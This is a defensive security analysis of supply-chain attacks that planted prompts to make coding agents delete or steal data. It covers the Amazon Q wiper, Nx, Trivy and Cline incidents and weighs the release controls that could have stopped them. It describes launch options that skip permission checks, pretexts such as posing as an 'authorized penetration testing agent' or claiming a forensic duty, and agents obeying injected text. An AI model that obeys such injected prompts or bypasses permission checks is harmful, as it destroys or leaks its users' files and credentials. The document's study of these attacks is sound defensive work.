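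For *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) used Google's Gemini agent on a Mac to run a prompt from the later Nx attack. Gemini's first search command failed because macOS did not support two of its options. The agent read the error, rewrote the command and found 37,810 files. A script with the same mistake would have found nothing, unless its author had planned for the error.

The July intruder relied on this ability by telling the agent to discover AWS profiles, consult the documentation and handle errors. But a script could have done much of this, since Amazon's command-line tools can list a user's profiles and a simple loop can try the deletions with each one. An agent would have had more of an advantage against less predictable obstacles, such as a server with deletion protection turned on.

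Adaptability also didn't help with the step that failed. A model can correct its own commands only once it is running, and the command meant to start it was fixed text, so a mistake in that command stopped the attack as it would have stopped an ordinary script.

### Hiding from scanners

Many security scanners search for patterns from earlier attacks. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, commands that a language model writes on the spot may be harder to detect because they keep changing. MITRE's example is LAMEHUG, the hacking group APT28's malware, which used a model hosted on the website Hugging Face. An attacker who uses a hosted model in this way does not need the victim to have an agent installed.

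The Amazon Q prompt did little to disguise the attack, because it named three AWS deletion commands. The launch options were also in ordinary code, where a text search for `--trust-all-tools` would have found them. That option has legitimate uses, so its presence alone does not prove an attack, but an editor extension has little reason to start a separate agent with permission questions turned off every time the editor opens.

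The downloader and the movable tag hid the payload from anyone reading `master`, and they would have hidden a script just as well.

A prompt may be more useful for hiding an attack once it is running. In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, McCarty describes the use of local agents as an evolution of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on the machine. Security software that normally allows an agent to read and change files might also allow it when the agent is acting for an attacker. Other trusted tools offer the same advantage, including Amazon's command-line program for managing cloud services.

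### Using the developer's permissions

The agent would not have given the July intruder any extra permissions on the machine, because the extension's code already ran with the developer's permissions.

The developer also had not agreed to let the agent delete things, because the intruder's launch options skipped the agent's requests for permission. Those options do not remove the operating system's own limits. In McCarty's test, macOS still kept Gemini out of parts of the user's Library folder.

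An agent can be more useful to an attacker when the developer has connected it to other services, such as a company's chat or ticketing system. A script could use those services too, but its author would have to write code for each one. The July intruder did not try to use connected services, but an attacker did in February 2026.

### MITRE's classification and the loss of control

MITRE lists the Amazon Q incident as case AML.CS0047 and divides it into seven steps:

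1. The intruder writes the prompt.
2. The intruder obtains the GitHub token.
3. The intruder commits the malicious code, which goes into version 1.84.0.
4. Users run that version.
5. The extension deploys an agent.
6. The agent receives the prompt.
7. The agent deletes files and cloud resources.

Steps 2 to 4 could occur in almost any supply-chain attack, which supports Moore's view of how the intruder got in. The other steps depend on AI. MITRE classifies step 5 under "Deploy AI Agent", a technique it added in January 2026, and step 6 as prompt injection. Prompt injection often means hiding hostile instructions in something a model reads while working for somebody else. Here, the intruder tried to start a new session and give the instructions directly.

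MITRE describes the last three steps as if they had happened, but its summary of the case, as copied in PromptRiskDB's *Deploy AI Agent*, quotes AWS's statement that the code failed.

According to MITRE, letting an agent decide how to achieve the attacker's goals "also represents a loss of control for the adversary." An attacker can test a script and expect it to do much the same on similar machines, but a model might refuse, misunderstand the task or search the wrong folder, and it might do something different the next time. An attack that began six weeks after the intruder planted the Amazon Q code shows how much this loss of control can hinder an attacker.

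### The Nx packages

On 26 August 2025, an attacker began publishing malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software projects, on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, the attacker had stolen a publishing token through a vulnerable GitHub workflow, so this attack also began with a build system that exposed a credential. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) reports that Nx was downloaded about 4 million times a week. The malicious versions were online for just over five hours, according to the security company StepSecurity.

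The malware ran as soon as npm had installed the package. Its ordinary code collected GitHub and npm tokens and the machine's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. The malware also looked for the Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line agents and ran them with a prompt to list potentially sensitive files, using options meant to bypass their permission checks. It then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

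The attacker started Amazon's agent with `q chat --trust-all-tools --no-interactive`. The July command had the same options but lacked the word `chat`. Wiz saw Q refuse some of the attacker's requests, so the longer command could reach the model. This makes the missing word a more plausible explanation for the July failure, but it remains unproven because nobody has published a test of the shorter command.

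StepSecurity called the Nx attack the first known case of attackers using developers' AI assistants in a supply-chain attack. Amazon had shipped the wiper prompt 40 days earlier, so the claim is right only for attacks in which the assistants actually started.

#### What the agents contributed

The Nx attack allows a rough comparison of prompts and ordinary code because the attacker used both on the same machines. The attack leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, and researchers verified over 2,000 different secrets. Wiz had data on more than a thousand of these victims. The agents' searches led to the upload of over 20,000 files from 225 users, but Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in those files.

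The attacker later used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. Ordinary code had collected those tokens, so this part of the attack did not need an agent either.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The ordinary code took valuable tokens from predictable places, and the agents had the harder job of finding whatever else was worth stealing. Still, Wiz found that they often failed:

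- About half of the victims had at least one of the agents installed. Only 5% had Amazon Q.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Q, which uses Claude models, also refused some, and Gemini refused less often.
- Gemini's default limits on which folders it could use blocked almost a quarter of its runs.
- Many agents searched only the folder that contained Nx and found 14 or 15 harmless files.
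- Some agents could not run properly because of login problems or a lack of credit.

The AI part of the attack stole data in under a quarter of cases. That figure seems to include victims who had no agent, so the success rate was probably higher among those who had one.

The 5% figure also suggests the July prompt would have missed many of its intended victims. Users of the Amazon Q extension were presumably more likely than Nx users to have installed `q`, but nobody has published a figure for them.

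#### Changing the prompt during the attack

The Nx attacker published several versions of the prompt within about two hours. McCarty found four and ran them with Claude and Gemini, using the options that turn off permission questions. He reported these success rates:

| What the attacker asked for | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Files related to cryptocurrency wallets and keys | 100% | 0% |
| Text files, as an "authorized penetration testing agent" | 50% | 100% |
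| Text and configuration files, as a "file-search agent" | 0% | 20% |
| A narrower search for configuration files on Linux | 50% | 50% |

These are rough figures from one researcher's Mac, and some are based on very few runs (the 20% is two successes in ten attempts), but they show how much the result depended on the wording and the model. No version worked reliably with both agents, and McCarty concluded that the attacker was testing prompts on real victims.

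In the second prompt, the attacker claimed to be doing penetration testing, or authorised security testing. Wiz wrote that this phrase led to refusals, but Claude complied every time in McCarty's tests. Wiz was studying what happened on victims' machines. McCarty published his results two weeks later, and the model or its safeguards may have changed in between. Wiz also lists version 21.7.0 of Nx among the packages containing the phrase, but McCarty found the "file-search agent" prompt there, so some of the refusals that Wiz linked to the phrase may have been responses to a different prompt.

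### The Trivy extension

In February 2026, an attacker put a prompt in another VS Code extension, the one for Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used vulnerability scanner. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the attacker opened a pull request that made an automated workflow run their code with access to a powerful GitHub token. The token gave the attacker access to the credentials Aqua used to publish its extensions.

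The attacker released versions 1.8.12 and 1.8.13 of the Aqua Trivy extension on OpenVSX, a marketplace separate from Microsoft's. Van der Zee and Burckhardt found in *Unauthorized AI Agent Execution Code Published to OpenVSX in Aqua Trivy* that the added code was not in the extension's public repository. So someone could have read all the source code on GitHub without seeing the attack.

Cohen wrote that the attacker stole the token and published the extension within 45 minutes on 28 February. Robert's timeline in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* is longer, and more reliable because it draws on a maintainer's account of GitHub's audit logs. That account shows unauthorised use of the token from 27 February. Robert dates version 1.8.12 to that day and 1.8.13 to the next, and estimates that users were exposed for about 34 hours.

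#### Leaving the theft to the agents

Whenever a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents in the background: Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro (the successor to Amazon's `q`). It discarded their output so the developer would not see it.

According to Cohen, the attacker chose every launch option to bypass an agent's permission system. But in the code Cohen published, the command for Kiro has only `--no-interactive` and no option to trust the agent's tools. If Kiro works as the older Q agent's help text describes, the command would have failed at the first action that needed permission, unless the user had already trusted the tools.

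The prompt in version 1.8.12 was about 2,000 words long. The attacker presented the task as a forensic investigation. The agent had to collect keys, cloud credentials and financial data and send them through every channel it could find, including email, Slack and whistleblower hotlines. The attacker described compliance as a legal duty and refusal as obstruction.

Here a prompt had its greatest advantage over a script, because the attacker did not need to know which services a developer used or write code for each one. But the attacker also gave up a lot of control. An agent that followed the instructions might have sent the stolen data to the victim's colleagues, who could have raised the alarm, instead of somewhere the attacker could read it.

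The agent's instructions in version 1.8.13 were more specific. It was to save information about the developer's tools, login sessions and tokens in a file called `REPORT.MD`, then upload the file to a new GitHub repository called `posture-report-trivy` in the developer's own account. A company watching its network could mistake the upload for normal use of GitHub.

The Nx attacker had used ordinary code to steal the most valuable data and agents for an extra search. In the Trivy extension, the agents were supposed to do all the stealing, so a refusal could have stopped the attack on that machine.

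#### An unknown number of victims

Cohen, Robert, and van der Zee and Burckhardt all reported that no public repositories with the stolen data had turned up. Cohen suggested that either nobody had installed version 1.8.13 or the data had left through other channels. The agents may also have refused or made mistakes. A search of public repositories would miss private ones and anything an agent had sent by email. Robert noted that nobody had published installation figures for either version.

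The official record, NIST's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* (2026), lists only one of the two versions, 1.8.12, and adds that nobody has identified other affected files. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), an entry in another public vulnerability database, lists both and describes the malicious behaviour as "further refined" in 1.8.13. A company that relied on the CVE entry alone could have missed 1.8.13.

GitHub gave the Trivy flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Amazon had given its own flaw 5.1 under the same version of the scoring system. GitHub rated the possible impact as high in every category, while Amazon's rating reflected a payload that did not work. The higher score does not mean the Trivy attack did more damage, since neither attack has a confirmed victim.

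### How often do agents refuse?

Cohen argued that coding agents in permissive modes do not check whether a claim of authority is legitimate but "execute it." This is too strong, because Claude refused almost a quarter of the malicious requests in the Nx attack, even though the attacker had tried to turn off its permission prompts.

Cohen also reports that, in the same campaign, the attacker changed a file of instructions for Claude Code, which another project used to review pull requests. Claude Code refused to follow the new instructions and posted a warning within 82 seconds. It refused a subtler version 12 minutes later. But Claude Code was reviewing an outsider's changes and could see that the instructions were among them, whereas the agents in the Trivy attack would have received the prompt as if the developer had typed it.

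*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports more systematic tests, with 1,070 attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of direct execution, running the malicious payload in 2.3% of tests. The rate also depended on the program around the model. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 2.4% to 27.1% when it ran in OpenHands, an agent program that relied on the model's own judgement to refuse attacks.

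Low success rates don't always mean that a model recognised the attack. Codex with GPT-5.4 had errors in 61% of tests, so some attacks may have failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

The tests also suggest how an attacker could reduce refusals. Models tended to reject long payloads containing words such as "exfiltrate" and "keylogger", but three models accepted a nine-line file as routine Python setup. The July intruder's prompt mixed maintenance language with open requests for deletion, so by that standard a model could have accepted or refused it.

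These figures don't measure the chance that Amazon's agent would have followed the prompt in July 2025. The skills tests used newer models and hidden instructions, and the Nx attacker asked for a list of files, which sounds less harmful than deleting them. Nobody seems to have published a test of the Amazon Q prompt on the model that `q` used at the time.

There is even less evidence about detection. There appear to be no published figures on how often security products caught the Amazon Q, Nx or Trivy payloads. Cohen recommended watching for an extension that starts several coding agents when a project opens, a behaviour that is unusual and does not depend on the prompt's wording.

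### Later attackers still used ordinary code

Some later malware used coding agents without trying to persuade a model to do anything. Tenable described malware that looks for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot and other agents, then adds a hook (a command that the agent program runs automatically). The hook starts the malware whenever the developer begins an AI coding session. The attacker benefits from the developer's trust in the agent and avoids the risk that the model will refuse.

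Ordinary credential theft has also continued. The Hacker News (2026) reported on TrapDoor, a campaign of more than 34 malicious packages across three software registries, first seen on 22 May 2026. Its targets included AI developers, but several of the packages used a shared JavaScript file to search for credentials and check whether AWS and GitHub tokens worked.

Moore was therefore right about the cause of the Amazon Q incident, and a working script would probably have been more dangerous than a working version of the prompt. The prompt did not help the intruder enter the repository or get the code into a release, and it made the attack more likely to fail.

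But using a prompt also has practical advantages for an attacker. The Trivy attacker could ask an AI agent to search every service a developer used, without writing code for any of them. This kind of attack will become more useful to attackers as agents become more reliable and gain access to more accounts. Harmful instructions in a software release may also be written in ordinary English, which a check designed only for malicious code could miss.

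## Which release checks would have stopped it, and which would not?

If a coding assistant's agent can run commands, changing a sentence in its prompt can change what the program does. Suppose the prompt includes "never delete files without asking", and somebody removes the word "never". The product still compiles and passes its ordinary tests, but the agent may start deleting files without asking. Such a prompt needs the same controls as source code: a named owner, review by a second person, tests, and a record of who changed which words and when.

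Testing a prompt takes more work than testing most code. A model may respond differently each time, so developers have to run the agent repeatedly on a disposable machine and look at the commands it tries. They also have to repeat the tests when they change the model or its tools, even if the prompt stays the same.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a review process for prompts but failed to enforce it. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that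 its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and add checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

Two months later, Grok made Nazi references after another change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to an update to an "upstream code path". Reviewing the main prompt is therefore not enough if other code can alter the model's behaviour.

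A rule that covered only the prompts Amazon's developers had written for the extension would have missed the wiper prompt, because the intruder put it in a backup file and passed it to a different program. A useful rule would have covered any text the product sends to an agent, as well as the command that starts the agent and the permissions that command grants.

### Testing each control against the attack

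| Control | What it would have blocked | How the intruder might still have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic builds of strangers' code | The theft of the token | Get past a faulty filter, or hide hostile code in a request that a maintainer approves |
| Read-only token | Any commit made with the stolen token | Find another credential with write access |
| Short-lived token | Commits made two weeks after the theft | Commit while the token still works |
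| Protected branch with a required second reviewer | The downloader's entry into `master` | Use an account exempt from the rule, or deceive the reviewer |
| Signed commits | Unsigned commits | Sign with their own key, if the rule accepts any valid signature |
| Builds that cannot fetch unreviewed files | The download of the replacement startup file | Put the prompt directly into `master` |
| Comparison of the package with the reviewed source | The release of the altered startup file | Exploit a comparison that runs the same packaging script |
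| Human approval before publishing | Nothing, unless the approver inspects the package | Rely on the approver to check only the version number and changelog |
| Behavioural test of the finished package | The release of an extension that starts an agent unasked | Delay the command, or have it detect the test machine |

A read-only token would have been the simplest way to stop the intruder. A ban on building strangers' code, or a review rule without exceptions, would probably also have worked. Once the downloader was on `master`, Amazon's best chances of stopping the attack were blocking the download, comparing the package with its source, or watching what the package did.

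#### Before the code reached the repository

Amazon had public warning that code in a build could steal secrets from memory. *Lessons from AWS CodeBuild’s Memory-Dump Incident (CVE-2025-8217)* (Kumar, 2025) describes a similar theft from March 2025, four months before the wiper prompt. Attackers altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, an add-on for GitHub's automation that more than 23,000 repositories used. Their code searched the build machine's memory for secrets and printed them in the build logs, which anyone could read if the repository was public.

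Requiring approval before such builds takes up maintainers' time and makes outside contributors wait for test results. It also doesn't stop attacks that don't depend on building a pull request. In April 2026, an attacker took over the release process of elementary-data, a Python package with more than 1.1 million monthly downloads, by posting one comment on a pull request. According to Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP’s Supply Chain Attacks*, an automated workflow pasted the comment's text into a shell command, so the machine ran the attacker's code.

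The same attack shows the limits of the short-lived tokens that Matt Moore of Chainguard recommended. Kumar credited GitHub's expiring default token with limiting the damage in March 2025. But the elementary-data attacker used a token with write access from the same automation system and published a malicious version about ten and a half minutes after posting the comment. Removing write access would have stopped the July intruder however quickly they acted.

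Limiting test builds to a read-only token would cause little disruption. The release process may need permission to create tags or publish files, but Amazon could give it a separate credential in a build project that outsiders cannot start.

#### Review and signatures

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software from tampering. Its two-party review rule requires at least two trusted people to review and agree to the final version of each change to a protected branch. The rule would have applied to the downloader, which the intruder committed directly to `master`.

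However, SLSA lets an organisation exempt a trusted "robot", an account that software uses to make routine changes, from review. Its list of threats includes an attacker taking over such an account, and it recommends requiring two human reviewers for the robot's changes. If the stolen Amazon token belonged to an exempt automation account, a review rule for everybody else would not have stopped the attacker. Wiz later gained administrator access to the JavaScript SDK's repository, which would have been enough to approve any pull request.

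A required review can still fail if the reviewer approves changes without reading them or misses harmful code disguised as something useful. SLSA states that it does not address either case. Mandatory review also slows urgent fixes, and a small project may not have a second trusted person to do it.

Moore told The Stack that enforcing signed commits might also have helped. A developer signs a commit with a private key, and others can check the signature. The intruder stole a repository token, which would not normally include a developer's private key. But Amazon would also have needed a list of people whose signatures it accepted. Otherwise, the intruder could have created a key for their own account, signed the commit and uploaded it with Amazon's token. Developers would have had to manage their keys, and Amazon would have had to give its automation a safe way to sign.

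#### During packaging

The downloader needed to fetch a file during the production build. It could not have obtained the prompt if the build machine had received all its approved files in advance and then been disconnected from the internet. This setup is close to a hermetic build, which uses only declared inputs.

Koi's *Amazon's AI assistant almost nuked a million developers' production environments* recommends watching for any build that downloads outside files while packaging. Modern JavaScript projects often download hundreds of packages, so a team would first have to record the exact version of each and store approved copies. Blocking only unfamiliar websites would have been easier, but it would have let this download through because it came from Amazon's own repository. The intruder could have avoided the download by putting the prompt in a normal source file on `master`, although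 a reviewer could then have seen it more easily.

Comparing the package with a new build of the reviewed source could have missed the prompt, depending on the build setting. If Amazon had rebuilt the extension with `STAGE` set to `prod`, the setting that activated the downloader, both builds would have downloaded the prompt and the packages could have matched. A build with a different setting would have produced a clean package, but Amazon would then have had to distinguish the planted code from the normal differences between production and test versions.

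An easier check would have been to use Git after packaging to compare the source files with the commit they came from. Git would have listed `src/extensionNode.ts` as changed. The check would have to run outside the packaging script, because an intruder who controlled the script could remove the check or restore the original file after compiling the altered one.

#### Before publishing

A human approver could have stopped version 1.84.0 only by inspecting the package's contents, because the version number was as expected and the release came from the right repository. A list of text added since 1.83.0 would have helped by showing the approver the wiper prompt. Requiring approval would delay every release, including security fixes when no approver is available.

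Amazon could have run a behavioural test by installing the exact package on an isolated machine with fake cloud keys and a decoy program named `q`. When the extension started, the decoy would have recorded an unrequested call with permission prompts turned off. The syntax error would not have hidden the call, because the decoy would record the command whether or not the real agent could parse it.

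Amazon would have had to test the production package rather than a development build. Even then, an intruder could have evaded the test by programming the extension to wait a week before acting or to do nothing harmful on a machine that looked newly set up. Such tests also take time to maintain, because AI coding extensions legitimately start other programs and testers must decide which commands are normal.

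### What an attestation for version 1.84.0 would have recorded

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a released file. Suppose Amazon had issued one for version 1.84.0, and a company had checked it before allowing the extension onto its computers.

| Item | What the attestation would have recorded | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Released file | The SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0 | Matches the file |
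| Source | Amazon's repository, aws-toolkit-vscode | Expected |
| Commit | The one tagged v1.84.0, from `master` | Expected |
| Builder | Amazon's build service | Expected |
| Settings | `STAGE` set to `prod` | Normal for a release |
| Downloaded files | Perhaps nothing about `extensionNode.bk` | May not reveal a problem |

Every item could have been true and the signature valid, and the company would still have installed the wiper prompt, with good evidence that it came from Amazon.

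The last row is the one most likely to have exposed the attack. Under SLSA, a build may fetch more files while it runs, and listing them all is only "best-effort". If the attestation had listed the download, an attentive reviewer could have asked why the production build needed a backup file, but an automatic check for Amazon's repository would have accepted the download.

#### What SLSA asks for beyond a signature

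SLSA divides its requirements for builds into levels:

- **Build Level 1** requires a record of how the software was built, but the record may be unsigned and is easy to forge.
- **Build Level 2** requires a hosted build service that signs the record, which helps to detect tampering after the build.
- **Build Level 3** requires the service to keep builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of their reach.

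None of these SLSA build levels would have exposed the downloader. The instruction to fetch the prompt was already in Amazon's source code, so the production build could fetch it without interfering with another build or forging a signature. SLSA lists hermetic builds, which run without network access, only as a possible requirement for a future Build Level 4.

Build Level 3 would not necessarily have prevented the token theft either. It protects the key that signs the attestation, but the July intruder stole a token that allowed changes to the repository.

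The version of SLSA current in July 2025 had no levels for source code. SLSA had removed the subject from version 1.0 and restored it in version 1.2, announced that November (SLSA, 2025). In principle, version 1.84.0 of the extension could therefore have met the highest SLSA level available when Amazon released it.

The new Source Track would have offered a better test. It has its own attestations, which record how a change entered a protected branch, and its highest level requires two-party review. If the marketplace had required this evidence, Amazon could not honestly have supplied it for a release containing a direct, unreviewed commit. The marketplace would also have had to check the evidence and block releases without it.

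The Source Track also requires projects to prevent tags from being moved or deleted, which would have made it harder to change the prompt behind the "stability" tag. But the intruder could have created a new tag after committing the prompt, or written the commit's identifier into the download address, so the build would still have needed a rule against using unreviewed commits.

### Malicious releases with valid attestations

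On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package versions with valid attestations under the name of TanStack, a widely used collection of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes the attack as follows:

1. The attacker opened a pull request from a personal copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran its code with the trusted repository's access.
2. The code planted files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps to make later builds faster.
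3. TanStack's release workflow loaded the planted files from the cache.
4. The attacker's code then copied a short-lived identity token from the release machine's memory and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so a customer who checked for them would have accepted the packages. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, and reached Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs reported that the security firm Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

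SLSA disputed several reports that the TanStack attestations met Build Level 3, because the build service did not isolate builds as that level requires. It placed npm's built-in attestations at Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but its specification supports the distinction, since it requires Level 3 services to prevent this kind of cache attack. Level 3 isolation would have blocked the route into TanStack's releases, but it would not have stopped Amazon's downloader.

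According to Trend Micro, the attacker behind the elementary-data release created a tagged commit outside the project's normal branches and used the project's real release workflow to build it. The attack did not depend on a poisoned cache. The project's own system signed the result, which passed the standard checks at PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages. Requiring every release to come from the main branch would have blocked that commit but not Amazon Q version 1.84.0, because the downloader was on `master`.

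Independent rebuilding would also catch some attacks and miss others. A separate organisation builds the software from the published source on its own machines and compares its package with the official one. SLSA argues that this would have protected customers from TanStack's poisoned cache, which existed only in the original build system. A rebuilder of Amazon Q who ran the production script with internet access would have downloaded the wiper prompt too.

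Monitoring could have caught the TanStack compromise sooner. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed after a test found a problem. The attacker had already used the stolen token to publish, so the failed test could not stop the release. SLSA recommends an alert whenever a failed run publishes a package. Amazon has not reported a failed run for version 1.84.0.

### The Cline release as a second test

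Cline is an open-source AI coding agent, available as an editor extension and a command-line program. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records one change from the legitimate version 2.2.3, a `postinstall` script, which npm runs automatically after installing a package. The script installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The compromise did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

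The incident began with a prompt that strangers could alter. In December 2025, Cline set up Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming reports on GitHub. Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that Cline's workflow put each report's title straight into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands. Anybody with a GitHub account could write a title telling Claude to install a malicious package, which Claude did in every test Khan ran on a copy of the repository.

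Cline's mistake resembles the one in elementary-data, where a workflow pasted a stranger's comment into a shell command. A reviewer who treated Cline's prompt as code would have had good reason to reject it. Khan recommended removing Claude's ability to run shell commands or write files in Cline's workflow.

The workflow could not publish releases itself, but it shared a cache with Cline's nightly test builds. An attacker could plant files in the cache, wait for a nightly build to load them, and steal its publishing tokens, which could also publish full releases. Khan reported the problem on 1 January and disclosed it publicly on 9 February after getting no reply from Cline. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of the disclosure.

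When Cline then replaced its tokens, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. It had checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page did not list the exposed token. A better check would have been to try the old token and see whether npm refused it. Someone used the exposed token eight days after the disclosure.

#### Different controls would have worked

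Cline told Khan that production releases already required a maintainer's approval. The attacker bypassed that approval by publishing directly to npm. Branch protection and signed commits would not have helped at that stage either, because the attacker did not need to change Cline's source code.

Provenance was much more useful in the Cline supply chain attack than it would have been for Amazon Q. Likhith (2026) reported in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that earlier versions came from Cline's automated release system and had attestations, while version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had none. StepSecurity, Likhith's employer, flagged the difference 14 minutes after that version was published.

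However, a warning did not block the release. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew its recommendation roughly eight hours after publication. To block the release, either npm would have had to reject the old token or the customer's software would have had to require an attestation. According to OSV, Cline now publishes through GitHub's automation with provenance.

Comparing the release with the source would have exposed the added script. Testing the program alone would have missed it, because the main program file was identical to the one in the previous release. Testers would also have had to monitor the installation.

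On 11 February, Cline told Khan that every version of its editor extension matched a tagged release on GitHub. This comparison is also weak. It can reveal an unexpected version, but it would have missed Amazon's 1.84.0, which had a matching tag. Cline checked its command-line program more thoroughly, comparing all 41 versions from the period with the source, and found them consistent. The malicious version appeared six days later.

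Cline described OpenClaw as legitimate and the payload as benign. Likhith considered the payload dangerous because OpenClaw can run commands, read credentials and keep a service running in the background. The disagreement partly reflects whether one judges the software itself or its installation without users' consent.

### What users can do

#### Delay updates

A waiting period gives researchers and developers time to find a bad release before most users install it. Likhith recommends two days for npm packages, arguing that researchers detect most supply-chain attacks within 24 hours. StepSecurity has an interest in this advice because it sells a tool that enforces such a delay, but several recent cases support it. Cline's release was available for about eight hours. Trend Micro reports that a malicious version of the command-line program from Bitwarden, a password manager, was available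 for 93 minutes and downloaded about 334 times.

VS Code's current two-hour delay would have ended more than 29 hours before Amazon released a replacement for the compromised Amazon Q extension. Even a 24-hour delay would have been too short.

Even with a two-day delay, an update tool could have selected version 1.84.0. That version became two days old on the evening of 19 July, and its replacement early on 21 July. Between those times, a tool that chose the newest version at least two days old would have selected 1.84.0 if the marketplace still offered it. Delayed updates therefore work best when the developer promptly removes a bad release and announces that it is dangerous.

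Waiting also leaves known flaws open. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* describes two later weaknesses in a component of the Amazon Q extensions. One involves a link in a malicious project that leads to a file outside the project's folder. VS Code users needed version 2.20 or later to get the fixes. A company can let security updates through early, but this works only if they are accurately labeled. Amazon had described version 1.85.0 as miscellaneous changes, so such an exception would not have applied to it.

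#### Keep an inventory of versions

An inventory of installed extensions would not have stopped the attack, but a company could use one to find the machines that still had version 1.84.0 after AWS withdrew it. VS Code can list installed extensions with their version numbers, so a developer can check a machine in seconds.

A large company needs software to collect these lists from every computer, and staff to maintain it. The company also has to look for modified copies, because a changed package no longer has the hash that AWS published. The inventory should include separate agents such as `q`, which the wiper prompt needed.

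#### Stop agents from running unattended

The July command depended on `--trust-all-tools`, an option that turns off permission prompts. A company could have used security software to block `q` from starting with that option, or allowed the option only on isolated machines without valuable files or cloud keys.

Blocking the option would interfere with legitimate scripts that run agents overnight or during automated tests. Those jobs would need their own machines with limited access. Telling developers not to use the option would not have been enough, because the intruder's code supplied it without their involvement. Blocking it also would not stop ordinary malware that deletes files without an agent.

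#### Remove the power to delete production

If the AWS credentials on a developer's machine had read-only access to production systems, AWS would have refused the wiper prompt's deletion commands there, whether they came from an agent or a script. Developers could use a separate, temporary login when they need to delete something, preferably with a second person's approval.

The inconvenience would be greatest in an emergency, when an engineer might need to replace a broken server quickly. Someone would also have to work out which permissions each developer needs and keep them up to date. Files on the developer's own computer would still be at risk, so the company would still need backups that the developer's account could not delete.

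Read-only access does not prevent theft. Trend Micro found that the malware in elementary-data used victims' AWS credentials to list and copy passwords and keys from Amazon's secret-storage service. A developer's everyday credentials should therefore not allow reading production secrets or deleting production systems.
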